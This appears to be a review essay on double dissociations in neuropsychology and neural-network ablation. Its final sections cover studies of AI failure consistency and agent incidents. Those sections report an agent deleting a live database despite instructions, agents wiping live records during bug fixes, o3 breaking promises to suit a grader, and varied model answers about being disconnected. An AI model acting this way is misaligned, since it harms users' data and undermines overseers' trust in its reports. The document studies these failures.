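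The scores of KT and WB do not show how the two routes are connected. Bullinaria notes that modules working one after the other could produce the same scores as modules working in parallel. He and others have also used simulated networks to ask whether the scores require separate modules at all.

### What the argument assumes

Cognitive neuropsychologists rely on three assumptions to infer how the normal mind works from two people with brain damage. Alfonso Caramazza and Max Coltheart did the most to spell out these assumptions.

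Modularity is the fairly weak assumption that the normal mind consists of somewhat independent components. A component can count as a module here without having all the properties that the philosopher Jerry Fodor listed as typical of modules.

Subtractivity, which Caramazza called transparency, is the assumption that damage removes or weakens components and connections but does not add new ones, so the rest works as before as far as it can. The assumption matters a lot in KF's case because he was tested eleven years after his accident. If his brain had built a new route into long-term memory during that time, his results would show only how his own brain had recovered.

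A patient can work around a problem without violating subtractivity, because intact components can take on new work. KF may have done this. He correctly repeated 8 of 30 pairs of digits when the two digits were half a second apart, and 29 of 30 when they were two seconds apart. Warrington and Shallice suggested that the slower pace helped him recall the digits from long-term memory, which healthy people would not need for so short a list.

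Universality is the assumption that the minds of all people without brain damage have the same components, connected in the same way. If HM's and KF's memories had worked differently before their brain damage, comparing the two patients would not reveal the structure of either one's memory. The assumption does not extend to the damage itself, which differs between patients, so Caramazza argued against averaging the scores of a group of patients. Averaging HM's and KF's scores, for example, would give mediocre results for both short-term and long-term memory, a profile that neither patient had.

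Glymour's *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology* (1994) expresses the last two assumptions in terms of a diagram with a point for each component and an arrow for each connection. Universality means that every normal person has the same diagram. Subtractivity means that a patient's diagram is the normal one with some points or arrows missing. The researcher sees only which tasks each patient can do and must infer the normal diagram from that.

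The cases of HM and KF cannot confirm these assumptions by themselves. Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, acknowledged that differences between people before their injuries, and reorganisation afterwards, could mislead researchers. He thought neither was a serious problem, because findings from patients agreed so well with findings from healthy people. The work on PV is a good example of this agreement. Baddeley and two colleagues had English speakers learn Finnish words while repeating an irrelevant sound, which keeps the short-term store for speech busy. This interfered with learning the Finnish words more than with learning pairs of familiar ones. The participants had no injuries, and each could serve as their own comparison.

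Researchers can more easily do without the assumption of universality when they study artificial networks, because they can ablate different parts in identical copies of a network. They need the assumption again to draw conclusions about other networks, and there it looks doubtful. For example, the networks that He and colleagues trained to track odd and even did not all work the same way inside. Subtractivity is no safer an assumption for networks than for brains, but researchers can test it in a network by recording what the remaining parts do after an ablation.

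### When one shared resource explains both patients

Even if all three assumptions hold, two patients with opposite losses may not have damage to different modules. Suppose that patient A has mild damage and patient B has severe damage, and that they get these percentages right:

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A (mild damage) | 95 | 70 |
| Patient B (severe damage) | 5 | 20 |

Patient A does better on task I than on task II, and patient B does better on task II than on task I. This pattern looks like a double dissociation, but it could arise from one module doing both tasks if the patients differ only in how much damage the module has suffered. For example, damage might leave A with 70% of some resource the module needs, such as working neurons, and B with 20%. If the score on task II falls steadily with the resource, A gets 70 and B gets 20. If the score on task I hardly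 falls until about half the resource is gone and then collapses, A still gets 95 while B gets only 5.

Shallice called this kind of pattern a resource artefact, meaning a dissociation that arises because two tasks respond differently to the loss of one resource they share. In a 1988 book, he proposed guarding against it by comparing the patients with each other on each task. A should do better than B on task I, and B should do better than A on task II. The patients in the table fail this test because A does better than B on both tasks.

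Now change one number, so that B scores 85 on task II instead of 20:

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 95 | 70 |
| Patient B | 5 | 85 |

If patient A scores higher than patient B on task I, but B scores higher than A on task II, a single resource cannot explain the scores. This assumes only that having more of the resource never makes anyone worse at either task. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the amounts the patients have left, A's higher score on task I requires *r*(A) > *r*(B), and B's higher score on task II requires *r*(B) > *r*(A). These cannot both be true.

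The crossed comparison also avoids the problem of tasks differing in difficulty, because it compares two people on the same task. One person's scores of 95 on one task and 70 on another may mean little if the second task is harder for everyone.

HM and KF pass the test, because HM could repeat far more digits than KF, and KF did far better than HM on the word pairs. KT and WB probably pass it too. KT read all the non-words correctly, and WB read none. WB was better at irregular words if his 90% score on real words overall is a fair guide to his score on irregular ones.

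Differences between patients can also arise by chance. Researchers often count a score as impaired if it is more than two standard deviations below the average of healthy people. A patient who is 1.9 below on one task and 2.1 below on another would then be classed as normal on the first and impaired on the second, although the two scores are almost the same. John Crawford, Paul Garthwaite and colleagues therefore proposed that a dissociation in a single patient should also require a statistically significant difference between the two scores. Their method compares the patient's difference with the differences between the same two tasks in a sample of healthy people, many of whom will also be better at one than the other.

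This condition makes each patient's dissociation more credible, but Davies points out that it does not replace the crossed comparison. Suppose that 90 is the lowest normal score on both tasks, that A scores 99 on task I and 88 on task II, and that B scores 50 and 91. Each patient is normal on one task and impaired on the other, and the gap between each patient's scores may well be significant. But B leads A by only three points on task II. If that lead is due to chance, a single resource could again explain all the scores, because B could have less of it than A without doing much worse on task II. The differences between the patients on both tasks therefore have to be significant as well.

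A current dispute about short-term memory depends partly on how severe patients' brain damage is. Some psychologists think people have no separate short-term store for words and repeat a list by keeping their long-term knowledge of those words active. They have suggested that patients like KF are too rare to be reliable evidence, or have subtle language problems that the tests missed. Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues (2025), in *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients*, responded with ten new cases. Nine patients could repeat only short lists of digits, letters and words, but perceived, understood and produced single words normally. The tenth had severe problems with single words but was better at repeating lists. Bormann and colleagues called this "unequivocal evidence" that short-term and long-term memory are independent.

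Majerus, Cowan and Oberauer (2026), in *No evidence yet for functional independence of verbal short-term memory*, disagreed. They cited a computer model in which a word's sound and meaning stay active for a while after the word is heard. Damage makes this activity fade too fast. Mild damage mainly impairs the model's performance on lists, while severe damage also impairs its repetition of single words. A single fault could therefore account for the nine patients, much as a single resource accounts for A and B in the first table.

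It does not so easily explain the tenth patient, since making that fault worse should lower scores on lists as well as single words. Majerus and colleagues explain such a patient differently. They propose that a language problem shortens the lists a person can repeat only if it affects something the memory test uses. People with semantic dementia, who gradually lose the meanings of words, can have trouble repeating lists of the words they no longer know while still repeating lists of non-words normally. Majerus and colleagues therefore want researchers to use the same words in language and memory tests. As evidence, they ask for a patient who has difficulty perceiving, identifying or repeating particular words in a language task but can manage them in a memory task. Bormann and colleagues' overall scores for lists and single words cannot establish this.

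## The objection that one breakdown fits many designs, and the reply

If two patients pass the crossed comparison, they must differ in more than how much of one shared resource each has left. The two tasks could still share nearly all their machinery, or share all of it but rely on its parts to different degrees. Critics have described many such designs, including imaginary cases and working neural networks, and some have concluded that double dissociations don't mean much.

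### Allergies, blisters and blind spots

The psychologist Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines someone who knows no anatomy and tries to infer how digestion works from what people can eat. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another the reverse. The same system digests both foods, apart from some subtle chemical differences, but the usual reasoning would infer a separate system for each. Two mental tasks could likewise share everything except one tiny component each, and damage to those components could produce an extreme double dissociation.

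Someone who relies on double dissociations can accept this example. Each food does depend on something the other doesn't. The mistake is to infer that everything else is separate too.

Chater's next example has no specialized components. One athlete has blisters from too much javelin practice and another from too much shot-putting. Each is now bad at the event they over-practiced but still good at the other, because the two events press on different parts of the hand. Yet both events use the whole hand and the rest of the body.

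In a third example, healthy people use their legs and right hand for two tasks, writing on a blackboard and picking fruit. Someone who injures their right hand can no longer write but can pick fruit with the left. Someone who injures their legs can write from a chair but can't pick fruit. This double dissociation arises only because each injury leaves a workaround for one task but not the other. Such a workaround, like KF's possible use of long-term memory to recall digits, does not violate subtractivity.

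Shallice's 1988 book gives an example that Davies quotes. One person sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but has a blind spot at 15 degrees, and another has the reverse. Different cells handle the two positions, so the double dissociation reveals a real difference. But the cells do the same job at different points on a continuous map, with no boundary between subsystems.

### What patterns of loss can identify

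The crossed comparison also assumes that having more of a resource never makes anyone worse at either task. Suppose a single process helps with task I but interferes with task II. A patient with a lot of it would do well on task I and badly on task II, and a patient with little of it would do the reverse. Davies describes a network by Christopher Kello and colleagues with a somewhat similar setting, which controls how strongly the units between input and output respond to the signals they receive. At low settings the network handled new items better than exceptions to the rule, and at high settings it handled exceptions better.

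In 1988 John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter test, called reversed association, which needs at least three patients or conditions:

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 90 | 60 |
| Patient B | 60 | 90 |
| Patient C | 40 | 40 |

A scores higher than C on both tasks, but A scores higher than B on only one task and lower on the other. If a single process always raises or always lowers each score, the two scores must either always move together or always move in opposite directions. Both patterns appear in the same data, which rules out every process of that kind.

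Even a reversed association shows only that the patients differ in at least two ways, not that each difference affects just one task. A single setting could also produce the pattern if performance on both tasks peaked somewhere in the middle of its range, because moving the setting in either direction would then make performance worse.

Glymour asked more generally whether any method could recover the normal diagram of components and connections from all the patterns of loss that damage could produce. One of his abstract examples can be illustrated with words. People can hear or see a word, and can say or write it, which gives four abilities: repeating, taking dictation, reading aloud and copying. In one possible design, each ability has its own connection from input to output. In another, all four abilities use one shared component.

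If damage only deletes components or connections, the shared design can never lose exactly one ability. Cutting the connection from hearing to the shared component, for example, removes both repeating and dictation. A patient who has lost only copying would refute the shared design. For a set of six designs like these, Glymour gives a procedure that eventually reaches the right one. The researcher always chooses a design that allows every pattern seen so far, skipping any design that allows all the patterns of another such design and more. The researcher will never know that the search is over, because the next patient may show a new pattern. Some designs allow exactly the same patterns, so no number of patients could distinguish them.

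Glymour's conclusion becomes much more pessimistic once damage can be partial. If copying demands more of the shared component than the other abilities do, mild damage could remove copying alone, so a patient who has lost only copying no longer refutes the shared design. Glymour calls identifying the structure "hopeless" without strong prior knowledge of which abilities demand most from each component.

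He also shows how partial damage can produce a double dissociation. In his example, naming a rectangle and naming an oval both require the same two components, but the first handles rectangles more easily and the second handles ovals more easily. A person with mild damage to the first component can name only rectangles, and a person with mild damage to the second can name only ovals. This pair of cases would pass the crossed comparison, which rules out one shared resource but not two.

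### Abstract and concrete words in one network

A network that reads words appears to work much as Glymour imagined. It models deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people misread words as others with a related meaning, such as "tree" for "forest". Bullinaria gives the scores of two patients whose reading problems showed opposite patterns. PW read 67% of concrete words correctly but only 13% of abstract ones, while CAV read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. The pair passes the crossed comparison, and an obvious explanation is that the brain has a module for each kind of word.

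Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced the same kind of pattern in a network with no such modules. The network, which came from his earlier work with Shallice, had 32 units for letters, which sent signals through 10 intermediate units to 98 units for features of meaning. The meaning units also exchanged signals with 10 "clean-up" units, in a loop that turned a rough initial meaning into the exact one. Further units turned the meaning into sound. The network learned to read 40 words, and every word used both the pathway from the letters and the clean-up loop.

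Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, and those features tended to occur together, so the loop became better at restoring a concrete word from a poor first guess. The loop helped less with abstract words, which depended more on a good first guess. When Plaut removed 20% of the connections from the letters to the intermediate units, the network's performance fell sharply on abstract words and less on concrete ones. When he removed 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, performance fell more on concrete words.

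McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, got a larger contrast from a simpler network, which learned the past tenses of English verbs. They deleted 80% of the connections in one copy before training it, and it got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions right. Another copy kept all its connections, but during training they blanked out the regular ending 60% of the time, to imitate a child who often fails to hear the faint final sound of "liked". This copy got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exceptions right. The pair also passes the crossed comparison, although nobody had damaged the second network. The simulation is a better guide to developmental disorders than to brain injuries in adults, because both faults were present from the start of learning. McClelland and Lupyan acknowledge that a real hearing problem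 would also affect some exceptions, which would make the contrast less extreme.

Plaut's network still had two pathways that could be damaged separately. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tried a design with fewer places for specialisation. They connected the letter units directly to the meaning units, and the meaning units directly to each other. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random. Damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually affected abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units produced only the concrete-word deficit.

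Malharin and colleagues conclude that damage to a single set of connections is enough for a double dissociation, but their standard of evidence is rather low. They measured how far the network's output was from the correct meaning for each kind of word, and counted a copy as showing the opposite deficit if its error was larger for concrete words. They required only one such copy. Among a hundred randomly damaged copies, a few will probably do worse on concrete words by chance, and a slight difference in error is not much like the gap between PW and CAV.

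### What happens in larger networks

Small networks can also produce double dissociations because they are small. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks with 8 inputs, 16 units in the middle (known as hidden units) and 8 outputs. The task was to copy a string of eight binary digits, but to flip the last three if the first four were all the same. This gave 224 strings that followed the main rule and 32 exceptions. They then removed single units and connections from one network, with these results:

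| Removed | Errors on rule strings | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit | 0.9% | 50% |
| A different hidden unit | 50% | 25% |
| One connection | 0.4% | 50% |
| A different connection | 41.5% | 0% |

A neuropsychologist who saw only these errors might infer that the network had separate parts for the rule and the exceptions. Bullinaria and Chater were more cautious. Although the network had twice as many hidden units as it needed, some were so influential that losing one changed a large share of the answers.

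Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, examined the hidden units of networks of the same size trained on the same task. In one network, ten hidden units each tracked a single digit of the input, and removing any of them mainly affected the rule strings. Three others responded to the exceptions, and removing them mainly affected those. The last three had no clear role, and removing them made little difference. The dissociations therefore reflected specialised units, but a unit's role did not always match the effect of removing it so closely. In a network trained on logic problems, one unit was tuned to both "if … then" and "not both … and" problems, but removing it impaired only the former, so the errors alone would have suggested too narrow a role.

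In a fuller 1995 study, Bullinaria and Chater made the networks larger. The double dissociations disappeared, leaving only single dissociations in which exceptions suffered more than regular items. Bullinaria's *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems* explains this by how networks learn. In a network that learns to read, practice on "dint" also improves "tint", because both need the same changes, while practice on "pint" makes "tint" slightly worse. Regular items therefore support each other, and by the end of training the signals that produce their outputs are well past the threshold for a correct answer, while the signals for exceptions are closer to it. In a large network each unit contributes only a little to any output, so damage gradually weakens all the signals and the exceptions fail first.

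In a small network, one unit's contribution to an output can be larger than the total contribution, because other units partly cancel it. Losing that unit can reverse the answer for any kind of item. Bullinaria found many such contributions in a network with 30 hidden units and very few in one with 100. He warns that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before researchers can trust its double dissociations.

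He later found an exception to the 1995 result. Items that appear more often in training also become more robust, so frequent exceptions can compete with rare regular items. When exceptions appeared about 30 times as often as regular items, a large network could show a double dissociation, given the right kinds and amounts of damage. The careful balancing this took may seem contrived, but real languages may provide a similar balance, because irregular words tend to disappear or become regular unless people use them often.

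### Whether the two results conflict

Plaut reported a double dissociation without modularity, whereas Bullinaria and Chater concluded that, in a large enough network, a double dissociation requires modularity. Bullinaria argues that they disagree only about the word "module". Each of the two places Plaut damaged contributes more to one kind of word than to the other, so damage to each produces a single dissociation, as Bullinaria's account predicts. Whether the two places count as modules depends on the definition. Fodor requires modules to be innate and closed to information from elsewhere, while Coltheart requires neither. Bullinaria suggests that researchers avoid the word "module" and describe what their models do.

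This seems largely right. Plaut's network has two modules in the weak sense that cognitive neuropsychologists assume, and the double dissociation correctly reveals them. But it does not reveal what each module is for, and it would be wrong to call one the module for abstract words and the other the module for concrete words.

Terminology does not explain everything, though. According to Malharin and colleagues, random damage to either pathway in Plaut's network could sometimes produce either deficit, which two specialised pathways would not explain. The network's size might explain it, because with only 10 intermediate units and 10 clean-up units, losing a few connections may have had erratic effects. Repeating the experiment with hundreds of units of each kind would test this. If the unusual deficits disappeared, Bullinaria's account would explain all of Plaut's results.

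### An inference to the best explanation

Davies accepts that double dissociations can arise without separate modules for the two tasks, but denies that this undermines neuropsychology. He finds little sign that neuropsychologists ever treated a double dissociation as proof of separate modules. Reaction times don't prove theories either, he points out, yet nobody publishes papers dismissing them.

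In his view, the networks are useful because they add serious alternative explanations. When the only alternative to separate modules was a diagram with no working mechanism, researchers accepted separate modules almost by default. Now they have to compare explanations by how probable each one is, given all the evidence, and how much it would explain if true.

The dispute over reading is an example. KT had trouble with irregular words and WB with non-words, and the standard explanation was that readers have one route for whole words and another for spelling rules. Mark Seidenberg and Jay McClelland challenged this in 1989 with a single network trained on 2,897 one-syllable words, both regular and irregular. It pronounced more than 97% of them correctly. It was worse than people at reading non-words, but a later network by Plaut and colleagues largely fixed this.

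Damaging a single network of this kind can reproduce KT's problem, including errors such as pronouncing an irregular word by the rules, but Bullinaria found that it cannot reproduce WB's. WB's case alone is therefore difficult for a whole class of models to account for. Chater likewise argues that a single dissociation, as in patients like WB, can be a powerful constraint if many models cannot produce it.

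The fuller version of the network theory has a second route, which runs from print to sound through meaning. Both sides now accept two routes but disagree about what the routes do. In the standard theory, people can read irregular words correctly only by the whole-word route, whereas in the network theory they can use either route, and they differ in how much they rely on meaning. This would explain why people who lose the meanings of words often start to misread irregular ones. The standard theory has to attribute that association to which brain areas the disease happens to affect.

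However, some patients lose the meanings of words and still read irregular words normally. Supporters of the network theory reply that these patients relied less on meaning when reading before they became ill. Coltheart calls this reply circular and unfalsifiable. It is hard to test because there is usually no independent evidence of how a patient read before the illness. Measuring how much healthy people rely on meaning when reading, then following those who later develop the disease, would be a fairer test than looking for more pairs like KT and WB.

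### How much a double dissociation is worth

Davies uses Bayes' theorem to express how far a double dissociation should change anyone's mind:

odds after = odds before × P(double dissociation | separate parts) / P(double dissociation | no separate parts)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. A ratio above 1 means the double dissociation supports separate parts, but if the odds of separate parts were low before, they may still be low afterwards.

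It is difficult to find realistic numbers for the fraction. For the bottom half, Davies uses an experiment by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow, who trained a single network to form plurals and past tenses. They made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. In 126 copies, regular verbs remained intact while performance on irregular verbs fell to half its original level or less. Only one copy showed the reverse. The probability that two copies chosen at random form an opposite pair is therefore:

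2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720) ≈ 1.3 in a million

The top half would require running the same experiment on a network with separate routes for regular and irregular verbs. If that network produced opposite pairs more often, a double dissociation would favour separate routes. The imbalance between 126 and 1 is also useful evidence. Plunkett and Bandelow point out that a single-route theory predicts that one kind of loss will be more common, while a theory with separate routes makes no such prediction.

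Knowing where the damage lies can raise the ratio. Davies shows this with invented numbers for a brain that has only two locations. If one system performs both tasks, he puts the probability of a double dissociation at 0.001. If there are two routes, he supposes an even chance that both are spread across the whole brain, which again gives 0.001, and an even chance that each has its own location. When each route has its own location, the probability is 0.1 if the two patients' lesions are in different places and zero if they are in the same place. If a researcher does not know where the lesions are, the overall probability with two routes is 0.0255, and the ratio is 25.5. If the lesions are known to be in different places, the ratio rises to 50.5.

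The increase depends on the two patients' brains having the same layout. It disappears if the locations of the two routes are as likely to be swapped between the patients as to match. Researchers who ablate identical copies of a network avoid this problem.

Researchers who ablate models can easily try many ablations and report the most striking pair. A random pair of Plunkett and Bandelow's copies had about a one-in-a-million chance of showing a double dissociation, but anyone who searched all 13,720 copies was certain to find one. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett describe such apparent dissociations as the expected tails of a bell curve. Neuropsychologists don't choose patients at random either, since an unusual pattern of loss is often the reason for publishing a case.

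Suppose a researcher chooses two parts of the cup robot's network in advance, without searching for them, and ablates each in turn. One ablation impairs gripping but not placing, and the other impairs placing but not gripping. For illustration, let the probability of this result be 0.20 if gripping and placing depend on separate parts and 0.02 if they don't. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so someone who thought it 20% likely that the parts were separate should now think it about 71% likely.

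Now suppose that the researcher tries 50 independent pairs of ablations and reports only the best. The probability of finding at least one double dissociation is:

- with separate parts: 1 − 0.80⁵⁰ ≈ 1.00
- without separate parts: 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The ratio falls to about 1.6, which would raise the same person's estimate from 20% to only 28%. The reported pair could look the same in both cases, so readers need to know how many other pairs the researcher tried.

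Reporting the results for all 50 pairs would be much more informative. With these numbers, about ten pairs should show a double dissociation if the parts are separate, and about one if the alternative is true. If exactly one pair did, the odds would favour the alternative by about 2,000 to 1, even though that pair might look very convincing by itself. If exactly five did, the odds would favour separate parts by about 11 to 1.

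The figure of 0.02 also implies that double dissociations are rare in every design without separate parts. A design like Plaut's, with two pathways that both tasks use to different degrees, might produce them as often as separate modules would. The likelihood ratio between those two explanations would then be close to 1, so further double dissociations would not help to choose between them. A better test would be a case where their predictions differ. In Plaut's network, having many features of meaning protects a word when the pathway from the letters is damaged, whether or not the word is concrete. An abstract word with an unusually rich meaning should therefore survive that damage about as well as a concrete word does. A module dedicated to abstract words would give no reason to expect this.

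## The view that many failures express no goal

The inferences discussed so far rely on failures that recur. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin in level after level, and KF never managed to repeat more than two digits. Language models' failures are often less repeatable, and a failure that happens only once may not reveal a goal or a missing part.

The idea goes back to a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023). People who worry about very intelligent AI often imagine it relentlessly pursuing one wrong goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that this assumes the AI would be "supercoherent", whereas humans, apparently the smartest creatures on Earth, are "a hot mess". In a small survey he ran, four people listed 60 AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known humans, and organisations. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and six more ranked them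 by how well a single consistent set of goals explained their behaviour. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. However, eleven people's impressions are weak evidence, and an entity with many goals would rank low for coherence even if it pursued each one skilfully.

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the rankings with measurements of how AI models fail when they attempt the same task many times.

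### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues used a standard statistical method that splits error into bias and variance. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. Statisticians usually measure variance by training a model several times, but Hägele and colleagues asked one trained model the same question repeatedly.

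Suppose a question has three options, A, B and C, and A is correct. We can write the answer A as (1, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0) and C as (0, 0, 1). The squared error of an answer is the sum of the squared differences from (1, 0, 0), which makes it 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Averaged over many attempts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence is therefore the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts. Here are the results for a model that always answers B and for one that answers correctly 4 times in 10 and splits the rest evenly:

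| | Always B | A 40%, B 30%, C 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | (0, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) |
| Error | 2 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Bias² | 2 | 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.54 |
| Variance | 0 | 1.2 − 0.54 = 0.66 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.66 / 1.2 = 0.55 |

For a whole set of questions, the researchers add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors.

### Thirty attempts at each question

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. They used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On the science and general-knowledge questions, it made three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples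 in the prompt. On the software problems, the researchers recorded which of the project's tests the model's code passed in each run. Their main measure used logarithms of probabilities instead of squared error, but both gave the same overall pattern.

The clearest result is that variance made up a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. This held for all the frontier models, although the slopes differed. On the software problems, for example, o3-mini started with the lowest share but had the steepest rise. The evidence from the safety questions is weaker, because results varied between sets of questions and the researchers plotted only the sets with noticeable trends.

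Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the result. But a higher error rate doesn't necessarily raise error-incoherence. If the second model in the table got the question right only once in ten attempts and still split its wrong answers evenly, its error-incoherence would fall from 0.55 to about 0.33. Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length of reasoning. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation. It does not show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model wavering between two answers will probably also write more.

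When asked one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt. The researchers picked this example because its variance was among the highest, but someone who saw only one attempt could have drawn either conclusion about the model's attitude to being switched off.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy general-knowledge questions, their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. The Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families showed a broadly similar pattern, except that error-incoherence did not rise for Llama 3 on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

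The researchers also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, and bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long sequence of steps. The variance has a different source in this experiment, because the networks chose each step without randomness. It reflects their 4,096 different starting points, not repeated attempts at the same problem.

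Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers averaged and left the bias unchanged, as statistical theory predicts. Averaging is little help to an agent acting in the world, which usually can't undo its actions and try again.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They do not extend this conclusion to goals that developers reward by mistake, because a model can learn a badly chosen training objective very reliably. They want more research on that problem.

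### What the measure leaves out

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that "incoherence" suggests a confused agent, when the paper measures only the make-up of a model's errors. A model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by this measure. The critique also argues that the results on model size lean against the paper's conclusion. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. In the discussion that followed, one of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The paper's abstract now says "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence". The researchers' revised blog post describes the relationship between error-incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent and calls the result on long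 tasks their most robust finding, which seems a fair reading of the data.

A more basic problem, which changing the name does not solve, is that bias exists only relative to a target the researcher has chosen. Suppose the cup robot has learned to clear the table and leaves each cup on the nearest other surface. It would make no errors if the target were an empty table, but a researcher who expected the cups on the shelf would see inconsistent errors, because the cups end up in a different wrong place each time. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear targets for this reason, and they acknowledge that their method is less informative about open-ended or hidden goals. When they removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could measure how much the answers varied but not how biased they were.

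A steady goal can also require varied actions. Someone trying to win at rock-paper-scissors should play unpredictably, and a commenter on the critical post noted that the measure would count this as incoherence. Actions can vary with beliefs too, as when o3 broke or kept its promise depending on what it thought the grader wanted.

Consistent failures are no better evidence of a goal, since a model may also fail consistently because it lacks ability, as Arghal and colleagues warned. The critical post makes this point about the networks that imitated a step-by-step procedure. The small networks had more bias because they were unable to follow the procedure, and nothing suggests that they had a different goal.

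The measure can also hide a wrong goal that rarely affects a model's answers. Suppose a model answers the three-option question correctly in 95% of attempts and answers B in the other 5%. Its failures are all identical, but only 0.005 of its squared error of 0.1 is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0.95. In general, if a model always fails in the same way, its error-incoherence is the share of attempts in which it doesn't fail. A high value may therefore mean only that failures are rare. To find out whether the failures have anything in common, a researcher has to compare only the failed attempts with each other.

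### Newer models

Hägele and colleagues did their research in summer 2025, and much more capable models have appeared since. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every model attempted each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words where the settings allowed, but small differences in computation still made the runs differ.

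Their measure of outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p* is the share of successful attempts at a task. It is 1 when a model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Consistency remained low even for the newest models, and models that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

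This supports the claim that greater capability has not made agents predictable, but it does not repeat the measurements by Hägele and colleagues. A model that solves a task in four attempts out of five has the same outcome consistency, 0.36, as one that solves it in one out of five, but if each attempt either passes or fails, the first model's error-incoherence is 0.8 and the second's is 0.2. Outcome consistency also does not show whether the failed attempts resembled each other. Nobody seems to have published the full split into bias and variance for the newest models.

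### Running a striking failure again

Hägele and colleagues cite an incident from July 2025 as an example of a failure that seems random. Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although the user had told it many times to change nothing without permission. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this incident and 95 others offline in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. In their version, the agent has to fix a bug in a project whose tests run on the live database and wipe part of it. In a control version, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped live records in about half of the runs where the tests used the live database and in none of the 15 control runs.

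An event that happens in half the runs under one condition and never under the other is not a random slip, but it isn't evidence of a wish to destroy data either, because running the tests is a normal way to check a fix. The rebuilt version can't show what the original agent did, since news reports leave out most of what happened before the deletion. The rate also depends on the software around the model. When Wang and colleagues ran two commercial coding products three times each on the same task, both asked for permission and neither deleted anything.

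The other incidents followed a similar pattern. The five main models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs, but in at most 1% of runs without the hazard identified as the cause in the original report. How often agents caused harm depended mostly on the situation they were in. Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation, while differences between models explained only 2%.

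Wang and colleagues also returned to the first harmful step in each of 208 harmful runs and had the same model choose its action at that point five more times. They classed only 14 of the runs as rare slips, in which the model took the harmful step in fewer than three of the five repeats and in none of three further repeats. This is compatible with the finding that long runs are inconsistent. Everything an agent has read and done before the harmful step may make that step very likely, although another run from the beginning might never reach it. Researchers who repeat a failure therefore need to report the point from which they restarted the run.

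Rerunning a task shows how often a failure happens, but not why. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that an agent that fails may have lost track of something it read earlier, failed to look for information it needed, or understood the situation and chosen badly. Repeating the crucial information just before the decision should correct an agent that has lost track of it. The critique predicts that losing track explains most inconsistent failures on long tasks, but reports no experiment.

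Wang and colleagues tried something similar by adding a warning about the hazard to what the agent had read. In 53 of the 208 runs, harm fell by at least half whether the warning came early or just before the harmful step. The warning had to come just before that step in only six runs. This is some evidence against the critic's prediction, but most of these runs lasted no more than about a dozen turns, which gave the agents little time to forget anything.

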